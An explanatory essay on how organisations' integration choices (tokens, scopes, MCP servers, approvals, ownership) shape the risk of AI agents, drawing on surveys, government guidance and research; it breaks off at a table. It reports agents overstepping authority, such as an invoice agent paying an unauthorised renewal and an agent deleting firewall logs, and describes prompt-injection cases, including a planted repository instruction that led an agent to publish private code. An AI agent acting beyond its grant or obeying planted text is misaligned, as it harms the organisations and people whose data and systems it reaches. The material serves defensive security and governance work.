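# Integration decisions and AI risk: how much depends on what organisations connect AI agents to

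## What does an organisation decide when it connects an AI agent to its systems?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is an operation that other software offers to the agent, such as running a command, querying a database or sending a payment. Organisations use agents to write and repair code, answer customers and search records, and almost all of this work requires access to the organisation's own systems. The organisation therefore has to make integration decisions: which systems the agent may reach, with which key, for which operations and with whose approval. These decisions affect risk because an agent can harm an organisation only through the systems it can reach. Risk also depends on properties of the model, such as how reliably it follows instructions and how easily a stranger's text can mislead it. Whether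 integration decisions or the model's properties matter more is an open question.

### From the model to the target system

A language model on its own produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The host, which is the program that runs the model, gives the model a set of tool definitions. To use a tool, the model writes a structured call, which is in effect the tool's name with the inputs filled in. The host executes the call, so the model never accesses the database or mailbox directly. The host then adds the result to the text the model is working from, where it can influence the next call.

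To use anything that is not open to the public, the tool has to present a credential, which is a key, token or sign-in that lets its holder act on a system. Each credential has a scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. The target system checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party may do this particular thing (authorisation). GitHub, a service where many programmers store and discuss code, shows details of the authorisation check in its replies to requests. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* gives an example in which one line lists the scopes the token has and another lists the scopes the action checks for.

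The standard picture of such a check comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which imagines a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor has matches something the guard knows. The guard does not learn why the visitor wants to come in, so a valid token with a wide enough scope lets an agent in whether it is doing what its user asked or has misunderstood the request.

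Many agents now find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard from the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic created it because every new data source had needed its own custom connection (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Under MCP, a small program called a server offers a set of tools, which any agent whose host supports the protocol can discover and call. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The standard leaves permissions largely to whoever installs the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and a server that communicates with the agent locally rather than over the web takes its credentials from its environment, meaning whatever keys the user keeps there.

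### The choices inside one connection

Connecting an AI agent to a system such as GitHub involves at least seven decisions: whether to connect it at all, whether the agent can only read or also write, whether it uses the live system or a copy, whose identity it uses, how long its credential lasts, which actions need approval, and whether anyone can undo what it does.

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended starting with no access and justifying each permission. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate access, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been blocked, and this goes unnoticed. Software does not always follow their advice. According to GitHub's documentation (2026), its MCP server switches on a default set of tools covering repositories, issues, pull requests and users if the installer does not specify any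 groups of tools. An installer who accepts this default makes several decisions about access without considering them.

Read and write access are easy to separate in principle, and GitHub's system for automated agent workflows uses separate authentication for each. Read access does not let an agent alter anything, but it does bring private data into the text the model works from. Whether that data can then leave depends on what else the agent can reach.

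The choice between a live system and a copy matters most for destructive operations. Deleting a table from a test copy of a database costs the time it takes to rebuild the copy. A copy full of real customer records still leaks real customer records, though. GitHub advises using different tokens for different projects and environments, so that the key to a test system does not also open the live one. Code has a halfway arrangement: an agent can write to a branch, which is a parallel version of the code, and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. The main version then changes only when somebody merges it. (The default set of tools on GitHub's server includes one for merging.)

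The organisation also decides whose identity the agent uses. A personal access token lets software act as the person who created it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that such a token has its owner's abilities, limited by its scopes, and stops working if the owner loses access. For long-lived integrations, or for access on behalf of an organisation, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which has its own permissions. An agent that uses a person's identity can never exceed that person's access, but it may inherit every repository the person has accumulated over the years, and the logs may not distinguish the person's actions from the agent's. Giving the agent its own identity avoids both problems, but a user with few rights may then be able to do things through the agent that they could not do directly.

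Credentials also differ in how long they last. GitHub allows tokens that never expire, unless an organisation sets a maximum lifetime. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a GitHub App can issue tokens that expire after one hour. They suggest that more powerful permissions should expire sooner. In their example, an agent may hold a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20.

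An organisation can require approval for the credential an agent uses or for the actions it takes, and the two are easily confused. On GitHub, for example, an organisation can require an administrator to review each new fine-grained token, the newer and more restrictive type, before it works on anything but public material. The administrator reviews the token once and does not see what the agent later does with it. When an action requires approval, the agent stops while running, before it makes a payment or deletes something, and waits for a person to approve it.

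How much approval to require depends on whether someone can reverse the action. Deleting a file through GitHub's server creates a commit, a recorded change that a maintainer can undo. If an agent publishes a private file and a stranger copies it, nobody can undo the disclosure. Parkinson and colleagues note that a disclosure can take seconds. They conclude that if misuse of some authority would be irreversible, the agent should either not have that authority or need approval each time it uses it.

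### One token, worked through

Parkinson and colleagues use the running example of a coding assistant that a developer has connected to GitHub through the MCP server. The developer signs the assistant in with a classic personal access token, the older type, and gives the token the "repo" scope. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the developer can access.

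GitHub's June 2026 list includes 39 tools with the default groups switched on and only the "repo" scope. Of the 16 that write, three change issues (the entries in a project's list of bugs and requests), seven change pull requests, and six create repositories or branches, copy repositories, or alter files.

Now the developer asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The assistant needs one tool that lists issues and one that reads an issue with its comments. Both tools need only read access to that repository.

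Parkinson and colleagues imagine that the developer has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. Thirty of the 39 tools require the caller to name a repository, so the token allows up to 1,500 pairings of a tool with a repository, of which the task needs two. This count gives every pairing equal weight, whether it involves reading a public list of branches or merging untested code into a product.

A fine-grained token could have matched the task far better, since its creator can restrict it to chosen repositories and to read-only access. But a developer might have ordinary reasons not to use one. GitHub lists several things that fine-grained tokens cannot yet do, including contributing to a public repository where the user is not a member and accessing several organisations with a single token. Later tasks may also need broader access, such as writing code to fix a failing build or working in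 another repository.

### Effective authority

The developer in the example meant to let the assistant read some issues, but gave it the ability to do anything its credentials and tools allow, whether or not the developer intended it. Parkinson and colleagues define this effective authority as the set of operations that the agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through a credential or tool server, each paired with the resource it acts on.

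The list of tools shown to an agent is a poor guide to what the agent can do. GitHub (2026) explains that its server checks the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools the token cannot use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool and GitHub's own systems refuse the calls that the token does not cover, so the list can include tools the agent cannot use. It is more worrying when the list omits things the agent can do. The "repo" scope also covers a repository's collaborators, its webhooks (automatic messages to outside addresses) and the management of an organisation's team memberships, none of which the default tools can change. But GitHub's installation instructions suggest keeping the token in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the machine can read. If the agent can also run commands with access to that variable, it can bypass the server and send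 requests directly to GitHub. Starting the server in read-only mode removes the writing tools from the list but does not change what the token permits.

The usual standard for judging such a gap is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Permissions beyond that are over-privilege. The rule mainly limits the damage from accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a breach of any of their principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, rather than treating the principles as absolute rules.

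### The confused deputy

Over-privilege concerns how much authority a program holds, but a program can also go wrong with authority it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler kept statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users of the compiler could specify a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

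It is hard to say which part was at fault, because the permission had a legitimate purpose, the code that wrote the output worked as its programmers intended, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using for each task. As a remedy, Hardy favoured capabilities, tokens that each identify a particular file and authorise writing to it. The user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have one for it.

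Surapani and colleagues apply the same analysis to prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, anyone who knows an email address can send text to an inbox that an agent has permission to read. If the agent acts on that text, the sender is in effect using the permissions of the agent's user. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case on GitHub, in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent is in one respect more exposed than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler received the user's file name in a place set aside for file names, whereas a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text.

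### Why an employee's role fits an agent badly

Most organisations already decide who may do what by attaching permissions to roles. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of an airline, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent may also print the list of passengers for his own flights. This works because the two jobs are stable and someone can say in advance what each requires.

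A general-purpose AI agent has no job in that sense. It may summarise issues in the morning and repair a build at noon, so a role that covers everything it might do gives it more access than each task needs. The access it needs also changes during a task. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that oversees MCP, observes that agents' tasks may span several systems, run for long periods and require further privileges as new information turns up. A narrow fixed role stops such an agent partway through its task, which is one reason researchers are working on permissions that change from task to task.

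People and other software can have loose permissions too. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. They note that excess authority survives in ordinary organisations because the people who hold it mostly never use it. An employee with access to the whole customer database usually has no wish to read it, and knows that someone may check the logs. Earlier schemes for rationing risky access relied on this restraint. They gave staff a budget and expected them to use it carefully, because anyone who ran out quickly was more likely to be audited. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent does not fear an audit, so other software has to enforce any limit on its authority.

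## How do organisations make these decisions, and who owns them?

In many organisations, it is unclear who is responsible for setting that limit. An AI agent can gain access to a system in at least five ways, and only one of them requires anyone to assess the risk first.

### Five routes to a connection

The quickest way to connect a coding agent is for an engineer to create an access token, choose its scope and put it where the agent can find it. The engineer decides alone, usually with a task waiting. Unless the organisation requires approval for new tokens, nobody else sees the choice, and the agent's later actions may appear in the logs under the engineer's name. If the agent damages a live system, the company and its customers bear the loss. Amazon's peer-review rule brings a second person into such decisions. The dispute over blame at PocketOS, a software company that lost a live database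 to a coding agent, shows how hard it is to settle responsibility afterwards.

A business unit can also buy an agent as part of a product, such as one for purchasing. The department head chooses it for its price and what it does, and questions about access tend to come up during installation, when refusing would waste the purchase. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by security agencies from five countries, describes an invented case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only once, when the agent starts work. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent. In such a case, the department knows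 what it bought and the IT staff can see the account's permissions, but perhaps neither knows both. Suppliers can also suffer losses, although they had no part in choosing the agent.

Employees make integration decisions too, often without realising it. An employee signs up for an assistant and is asked on a consent screen to let it read their email, calendar and files. One click issues an access token to the assistant's provider. The employee has then decided for every colleague and customer whose messages are in the mailbox and whose information may leak. The security team can see the grant only if the company's sign-in system records or restricts such consents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. That figure must be partly a guess, since nobody registers unsanctioned agents. Okta's *AI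 Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey from a company that sells sign-in software, found that barely half of organisations had a strategy for managing AI, and that usage policies were less clear than leaders believed.

Sometimes nobody in the organisation makes the decision, because a software vendor has made it for all its customers at once. The vendor may switch on an agent in software they already use, or give an existing connection new powers through an update. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action after an update. Customers learn of the change by reading the release notes or testing the product, yet they would bear most of any resulting loss. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes a case study of the pharmaceutical company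 MSD. By default, MSD confines agents embedded in vendors' products to those products' own ecosystems, so that they cannot act freely across its other data and systems.

The remaining route is a formal security review, in which the organisation decides before it connects anything and records why. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that sells workplace automation, did this for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, with a sample audited afterwards. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two programs, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes changes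 to live software. The boundaries between these groups are not entirely clear, since "access requests" are in the most automated group and "permission modifications" are in the one closed to the agent. Dayos also has a commercial interest in automation, and the case study gives the savings in licence fees but no error rate.

A review like this takes time that the other routes do not, which is a large part of why the other routes exist.

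### What the surveys asked

No survey from 2026 counts how many connections are made by each route. In several, IT and security leaders reported what their agents can reach and what has gone wrong. Companies that sell agent security paid for most of those surveys.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for *Agents Without Guardrails*, an August 2026 report for the vendor Cequence Security. All worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, and 91% worked in technology functions. According to the news site TechInformed, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. That figure combines 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. EMA did not break the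 effects down by type or severity.

In the same survey, 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. This is compatible with the 65%, because an agent can act out of scope using access it needs. For example, a customer service agent that needs permission to issue refunds may still issue one that it should not.

Although 94% were confident, only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required, while 38% said that agents got broad standing access with periodic reviews. Since 67% did not report minimal access at the start, at least 61% must have been confident without reporting it, though some of them may trim the access later. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) quotes EMA's Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report and places the gap "between what's written down and what's enforced".

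The sponsor's account slightly overstates the data. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* omits the distinction between "very" and "somewhat" confident, and states that 31% of agent pilots have been paused, discontinued or abandoned. TechInformed reports that EMA asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production: 19% of respondents said these were paused indefinitely, and 12% said the organisation had formally dropped them. The 31% is therefore a share of respondents, not of pilots.

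The other widely reported survey covers 1,100 IT and security decision-makers from 10 markets. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, described its results in October, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, identifies the publisher as Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into sealed-off segments. Of the respondents, 70% said that AI now makes decisions or takes actions on its own that they would have wanted a person to approve a year earlier. Even a small change puts a company in the 70%, such as letting an agent close routine support tickets while keeping human approval for everything else. Only 29% were comfortable with AI deploying code changes unsupervised, and 26% with AI granting or revoking access permissions.

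Only 49% of Illumio's respondents said that they could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. The 49% figure reflects a strict test, since a single gap in the logs is enough to fail it, but other surveys found similar weaknesses with different questions. In EMA's survey, 46% could not easily and completely produce a record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, reports research by the security company Palo Alto Networks which found that 40% of organisations had trouble reconstructing what agents did. This is one of the more believable findings, because security staff may want a bigger budget but have little other reason to invent a gap in their own records.

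Illumio also found that 69% of respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. When asked to name their two main controls, only 25% chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, which Zorz reports was the least popular choice. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were near the top. Respondents could pick only two controls, so the other 75% may well have such definitions but rely more on something else. Still, the ranking suggests that many security leaders accept the general case for restricting access but depend on the model's behaviour.

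### How far the figures can be trusted

The share of organisations that report trouble with AI agents varies widely between surveys. Two further surveys from the Cloud Security Alliance and its sponsors found 47% and 65%. When the security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs, the figure was 95%, according to *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026). It was 98% in a survey of more than 800 business decision-makers by Economist Enterprise, supported by the data-recovery company Rubrik, according to an article on the news agency AAP's website.

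| Sponsor or publisher | What counted | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and a sponsor | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Cequence Security | An agent acting outside its intended scope or authorised access, near misses included | 65% | TechInformed |
| Token Security | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | Cloud Security Alliance |
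| Illumio | At least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% | Lagonsin |
| Trellix | Insider risk from AI agents | 95% | Pogorelec |
| Rubrik | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% | AAP |

Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how the surveys defined their terms and who answered them. Illumio's 76% includes organisations where an AI system recommended something risky, whether or not anyone followed the advice. All of Economist Enterprise's respondents ran agents in live environments, whereas EMA included organisations that were still evaluating them. The sponsors sell remedies for the problems their surveys describe, which gives them a reason to prefer broad definitions but does not make the answers false.

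More fundamentally, self-reports include only what people noticed. An organisation with thorough logs will find more out-of-scope actions than one with none, so a high count may be a sign of good monitoring. The surveys also count organisations rather than agents or actions. A bank with a thousand agents and one near miss gives the same answer as a small manufacturer whose only agent misbehaves weekly. Even if EMA had drawn its sample of 202 at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

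The survey's wording matters more than its sample for judging how much risk comes from agents' access and how much from the model. The phrase "outside its intended scope or authorized access" covers both an agent that misused a permission it properly held, which is mainly a failure of the model's judgement, and an agent that entered a system without permission, which is mainly a failure of access control. EMA's 65% figure combines the two. The published results also do not compare organisations that restrict their agents tightly with those that do not, and a survey would need at least that comparison to support the claim that restrictions prevent harm.

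### Why excess permissions persist

Organisations were giving out too much access long before they had AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, which found that the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of the permissions they held. They also put the share of GitHub workflows that are over-privileged at 99.8%.

The GitHub figure counts a workflow as over-privileged whether it has one unnecessary permission or fifty, so it measures how often workflows have excess permissions but not how large the excess is. The cloud figure does measure the size, but it counts unused permissions, and some of those are still necessary. An administrator may go years without restoring a backup and then need to do it immediately. Neither figure is specific to AI agents or measures harm.

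Agents keep excess access mainly because people rarely notice it, whereas they soon notice when access is too narrow. The mistakes that Saltzer and Schroeder described follow the same pattern. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and do not want to disrupt a useful workflow, so they put off restricting the agent until they understand it better, and "that day rarely comes".

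Removing a permission also requires knowing that it exists. In EMA's survey, 47% lacked an automated central inventory of their agents, and in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, only 21% kept a real-time one. Failed projects make this worse. Mascellino reports EMA's finding that organisations had given many stalled pilots credentials and access to live systems and had not cleaned up afterwards. When nobody uses a pilot, nobody complains about it, and often no manager is there to close it down.

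Shared credentials also make it hard to remove an agent's unused permissions safely, because an administrator who cannot tell the agent's activity from a person's may remove permissions the person still needs. Survey results differ on how common this is. Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* concludes that most agents lack distinct identities and inherit existing permissions. In EMA's survey, only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials, while 54.5% said they required and enforced a unique identity for every agent. Another 32% said they required one but did not consistently enforce it. EMA's question was partly about policy, which may explain some of the difference.

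Asking a person to approve each extension of an agent's access may do little to limit that access. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove that people approve carelessly, because most of the requests may have been reasonable, but it does mean that the prompts rarely stopped anything. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to grant broad increases in authority simply to get on with their work, which would add to the agent's excess authority even though a person had approved each increase.

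### What the Five Eyes agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber-security agency, and partner agencies from the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the most prominent official answer to over-privilege. The agencies say organisations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A good deal of current practice already fails to meet that standard. In EMA's survey, 46% were expanding agents across several departments and live workflows.

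The agencies want each agent to have only the privileges its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is complete. They want high-impact actions to require a credential issued at that moment, and they want organisations to check an agent's authority at every request rather than once when it starts. They explain why with another invented case, in which an organisation has an agent that handles support tickets. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and approves the component's access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent continues to rely on the old approvals, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check would have given the system a chance to refuse. Only 34% of EMA's respondents said they evaluated authorisation when an agent attempted a specific action.

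Some of the recommendations protect the controls themselves. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs. The designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies suggest requiring it for system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it.

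To make agents accountable, the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that each agent has its own identity and cryptographic keys, and that a central register lists every agent. Systems should refuse any agent not on the register. Organisations should also set out legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies, and assign responsibility for errors. The agencies do not specify which person or department should own the risk, but they explain why it is difficult to work out afterwards who was responsible. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the details and a third carries it out, each may have acted within its limits, and the logs may be scattered across all three.

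The guidance carries weight because six agencies agreed on it, but its argument is based on invented scenarios and established security practice, not on incident counts or experiments that would show how much each measure helps. It also does not settle whether access matters more than the model. The agencies write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk" an agent can introduce, but they separately discuss models that find loopholes in their goals or behave differently under evaluation. Access and the model's behaviour both contribute in one of their examples, where a malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to "clean up" the firewall logs as well. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to write anywhere in the file system and because it accepts an instruction it should have questioned.

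### Singapore, NIST and the European Union

Singapore's framework, launched in January 2026 and revised in May, is more permissive and does not confine agents to low-risk tasks. IMDA asks organisations to assess each use, limit it by design, and decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

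IMDA lists five factors that affect how severe a failure would be, including access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. It lists five more that affect how likely a failure is, including the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. Access to external systems appears in both groups, because it gives an agent more to damage and exposes it to more hostile text. The quality of the underlying model is not on the list, but IMDA does not claim that the list is complete, and it is writing for deployers, who have far more control over what they connect an agent to than over the model. IMDA also prefers limits that do not depend on the model following instructions, such as blocking a tool rather than telling the agent not to use it.

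Both frameworks call for a unique identity for each agent and a central record of all agents. IMDA goes further by tying each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and by recording whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. It also proposes that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This would stop a junior employee from using an agent to read the payroll. But the rule restricts agents little if people already have far more access than they use, as the older figures suggest, because users could pass that excess access on to their agents.

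IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities among internal teams and agreeing the rest with outside parties. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* names model developers as one of those parties. IMDA's advice is more detailed than the Five Eyes guidance, but it still leaves the organisation to choose the people responsible.

NIST, the US standards agency, has long-standing guidance on access and newer, less settled work on agents. Its "zero trust" guidance, as TechInformed summarises it, is that systems should check identity and permission before granting access, and trust nothing merely because of where it is on the network or who owns it. On agents, OpenAI cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, an analysis of the responses to a request for information about agent security, and a draft specification for agent authentication that is not yet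 an internet standard. Quite basic problems remain unsolved. IMDA points out that current sign-in systems usually assume a single individual, and work poorly when one agent acts for several people with different permissions or starts further agents of its own.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it covers fewer of these cases. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties depend on the system's purpose rather than on what it can access, so an ordinary coding agent that can delete a company's only customer database would usually fall outside them. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital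 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

### Who should own the decision?

A suitable owner would know what the agent needs, understand the damage the connection could do, be able to refuse or revoke it, and bear some of the loss if it goes wrong. No candidate meets all these conditions.

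The owner of the connected system, such as the person who runs a database or payment service, knows best what damage a mistaken deletion or payment would do there. The owner can also block an operation regardless of the model's output, and OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. But the owner sees only the requests that reach the system and may not know what task the agent was given. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract, and the payment system's owner can't tell this request from any other invoice. The owners of two systems may also each approve a harmless-looking connection without realising that the same agent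 has both.

A chief information security officer (CISO) is better placed to see such combinations. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an organisation's security function define the combinations of authority that no agent may ever hold, and that the agent's owner decide what it may acquire within those limits. Giving the CISO the whole decision works less well, because CISOs do not benefit from the agent's work and often hear about it late. They are therefore likely to refuse too much or to approve things they have had no chance to examine. Personal risk also pushes them towards refusal, and Pogorelec reports that CISOs are worried about their own liability for agents.

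Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the CISO should own the limits on access and the means of stopping the agent. If an organisation names no owner, Nandakumara says, security becomes the owner by default. Illumio sells to security teams, who benefit from this division of blame, but the reasoning is sound. The business sponsor knows why the agent exists and gains from it, so has a basis for deciding whether wider access is worth the risk. Nandakumara adds that financial regulators in the UK and Australia already expect a named person to be accountable for AI outcomes. However, the sponsor may not know enough to judge the risk. A sales director may have no idea what a token's scope permits, and the data at risk may belong to another department. Sponsors also change jobs, and their agents' credentials keep working after they leave.

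The argument for holding vendors responsible is that they set the defaults. A vendor that ships its product with narrow permissions protects even the customers who never open the settings, which no single customer can do for the others. Nandakumara argues that "the vendor is never the answer", because regulators and courts have consistently held the deploying organisation accountable. That seems too sweeping, since OpenAI itself accepts that a platform that stores or passes on credentials is responsible for protecting them and for enforcing the access it provides. But a vendor cannot know whether a given customer has connected a test copy or the only copy.

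Model developers have the most influence over how reliably a model follows instructions and resists prompt injection, and they can learn from failures across many customers, but they usually do not know what each deployer has connected. OpenAI says the person or organisation that deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This rule suits model developers, although IMDA takes much the same view. It is fair to the extent that deployers can prevent harm by limiting access. If most of the harm would happen even with narrow permissions, deployers would be held responsible for faults that only the developer can fix.

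Some division of ownership therefore looks unavoidable. In the most defensible version, the business sponsor answers for the outcome, system owners can refuse operations on their own systems, and the security chief sets the limits that apply across all of them. Contracts specify the vendor's and developer's obligations. The obvious danger is that shared ownership can leave nobody taking responsibility. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. None of these surveys tested whether having a named owner reduces harm, so the argument for having one still depends on reasoning about incentives.

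## Why might connections matter more than the model?

Holding deployers responsible for their agents' mistakes is reasonable only if deployers' own decisions can prevent much of the harm. The best-known argument that those decisions can comes from a dispute about chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

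### Context the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link, but colleagues send each other emails like that every day. The page behind the link makes the email an attack, and the attacker never has to show that page to the model. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in disinformation, where an attacker can ask for an accurate summary of some news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where the attacker uses its output. For phishing, those defences include email scanners and lists of malicious addresses.

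Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It is mainly about people who misuse a model, and they say it applies "less strongly" to accidents and prompt injection, which are the larger worries for an organisation running its own agents. They also accept that it makes sense to train a model to refuse outputs that are harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children.

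*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes a stronger version of the argument for agents. The command delete_user(7731) is harmless as text. Whether running it does harm depends on what the user authorised and on whether the instruction came from the user or from a planted document. The paper calls an action over-privileged when the authority it exercises exceeds what the user granted. Li and Zhao hold that neither the grant nor the origin of the instruction appears in the text the model reads, so training cannot make the model take them into account. Something outside the model has to record the grant and check each action against it. They add that training a model to refuse is the wrong remedy, since the safe course is usually to do the task with less access.

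The case for an outside check is convincing, but Li and Zhao understate how much the model can see. The host can state the limits of the agent's authority in its instructions, and a configuration file may show that a database is live. Li and Zhao's opening example also shows how much the model can matter. An agent retrieved text containing a request to delete a user's account as part of a "QA" test. With the same request and tool, the original model refused, but a version specially trained to resist prompt injection carried out the deletion in 78% of such attacks. The training had taught the model to look for suspicious wording, which these requests lacked.

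In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions, so the disagreement is largely about how common they are. For agents they seem fairly common. Obeying a stranger's email against the user's wishes is a mistake in almost any organisation, so a developer can train against it without knowing what each customer has connected. The developer can do much less to stop an agent from wrongly deleting a database table, because whether that is a mistake depends on whether somebody needed the table.

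### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long judged systems in their context of use. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this downstream safety. Researchers studying the most advanced models mostly work upstream, testing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever anyone later uses it for. A deployer can use upstream results, such as how often a model obeys planted instructions in a laboratory test, but also needs to know how often attackers will send such instructions, what the agent can reach, and whether anyone would notice in time.

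Stein (2026) similarly argues in *How are AI agents used?* that the model determines how strongly an agent tends to misbehave, while the agent's tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. Stein, whose count of public tools Surapani and colleagues cite, also estimates that tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on downloads, so it does not show how often agents called the tools. But if it is roughly right, the same flaw in a model can now do damage in more places.

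### Expected loss

A simple formula shows how the model and its connections combine:

Expected annual loss = *N* × *p*(model, surroundings) × *L*(authority)

Here *N* is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, *p* is the chance that a task leads to a harmful action, and *L* is the average loss from such an action, given what the agent is authorised to do. *p* depends on the agent's surroundings as well as the model. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents and found harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that contained the reported hazard, compared with at most 1% of sessions without it.

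Suppose a company's agent does 10,000 tasks a year and attempts something destructive once in every 2,000 tasks, or five times a year. Each attempt costs $200,000 if the agent is working on the live database and $500 if it is working on a copy. The company could switch to a model that makes a tenth as many destructive attempts, move the agent to the copy, or do both.

| Expected annual loss (invented figures) | Live database | Copy |
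|---|---|---|
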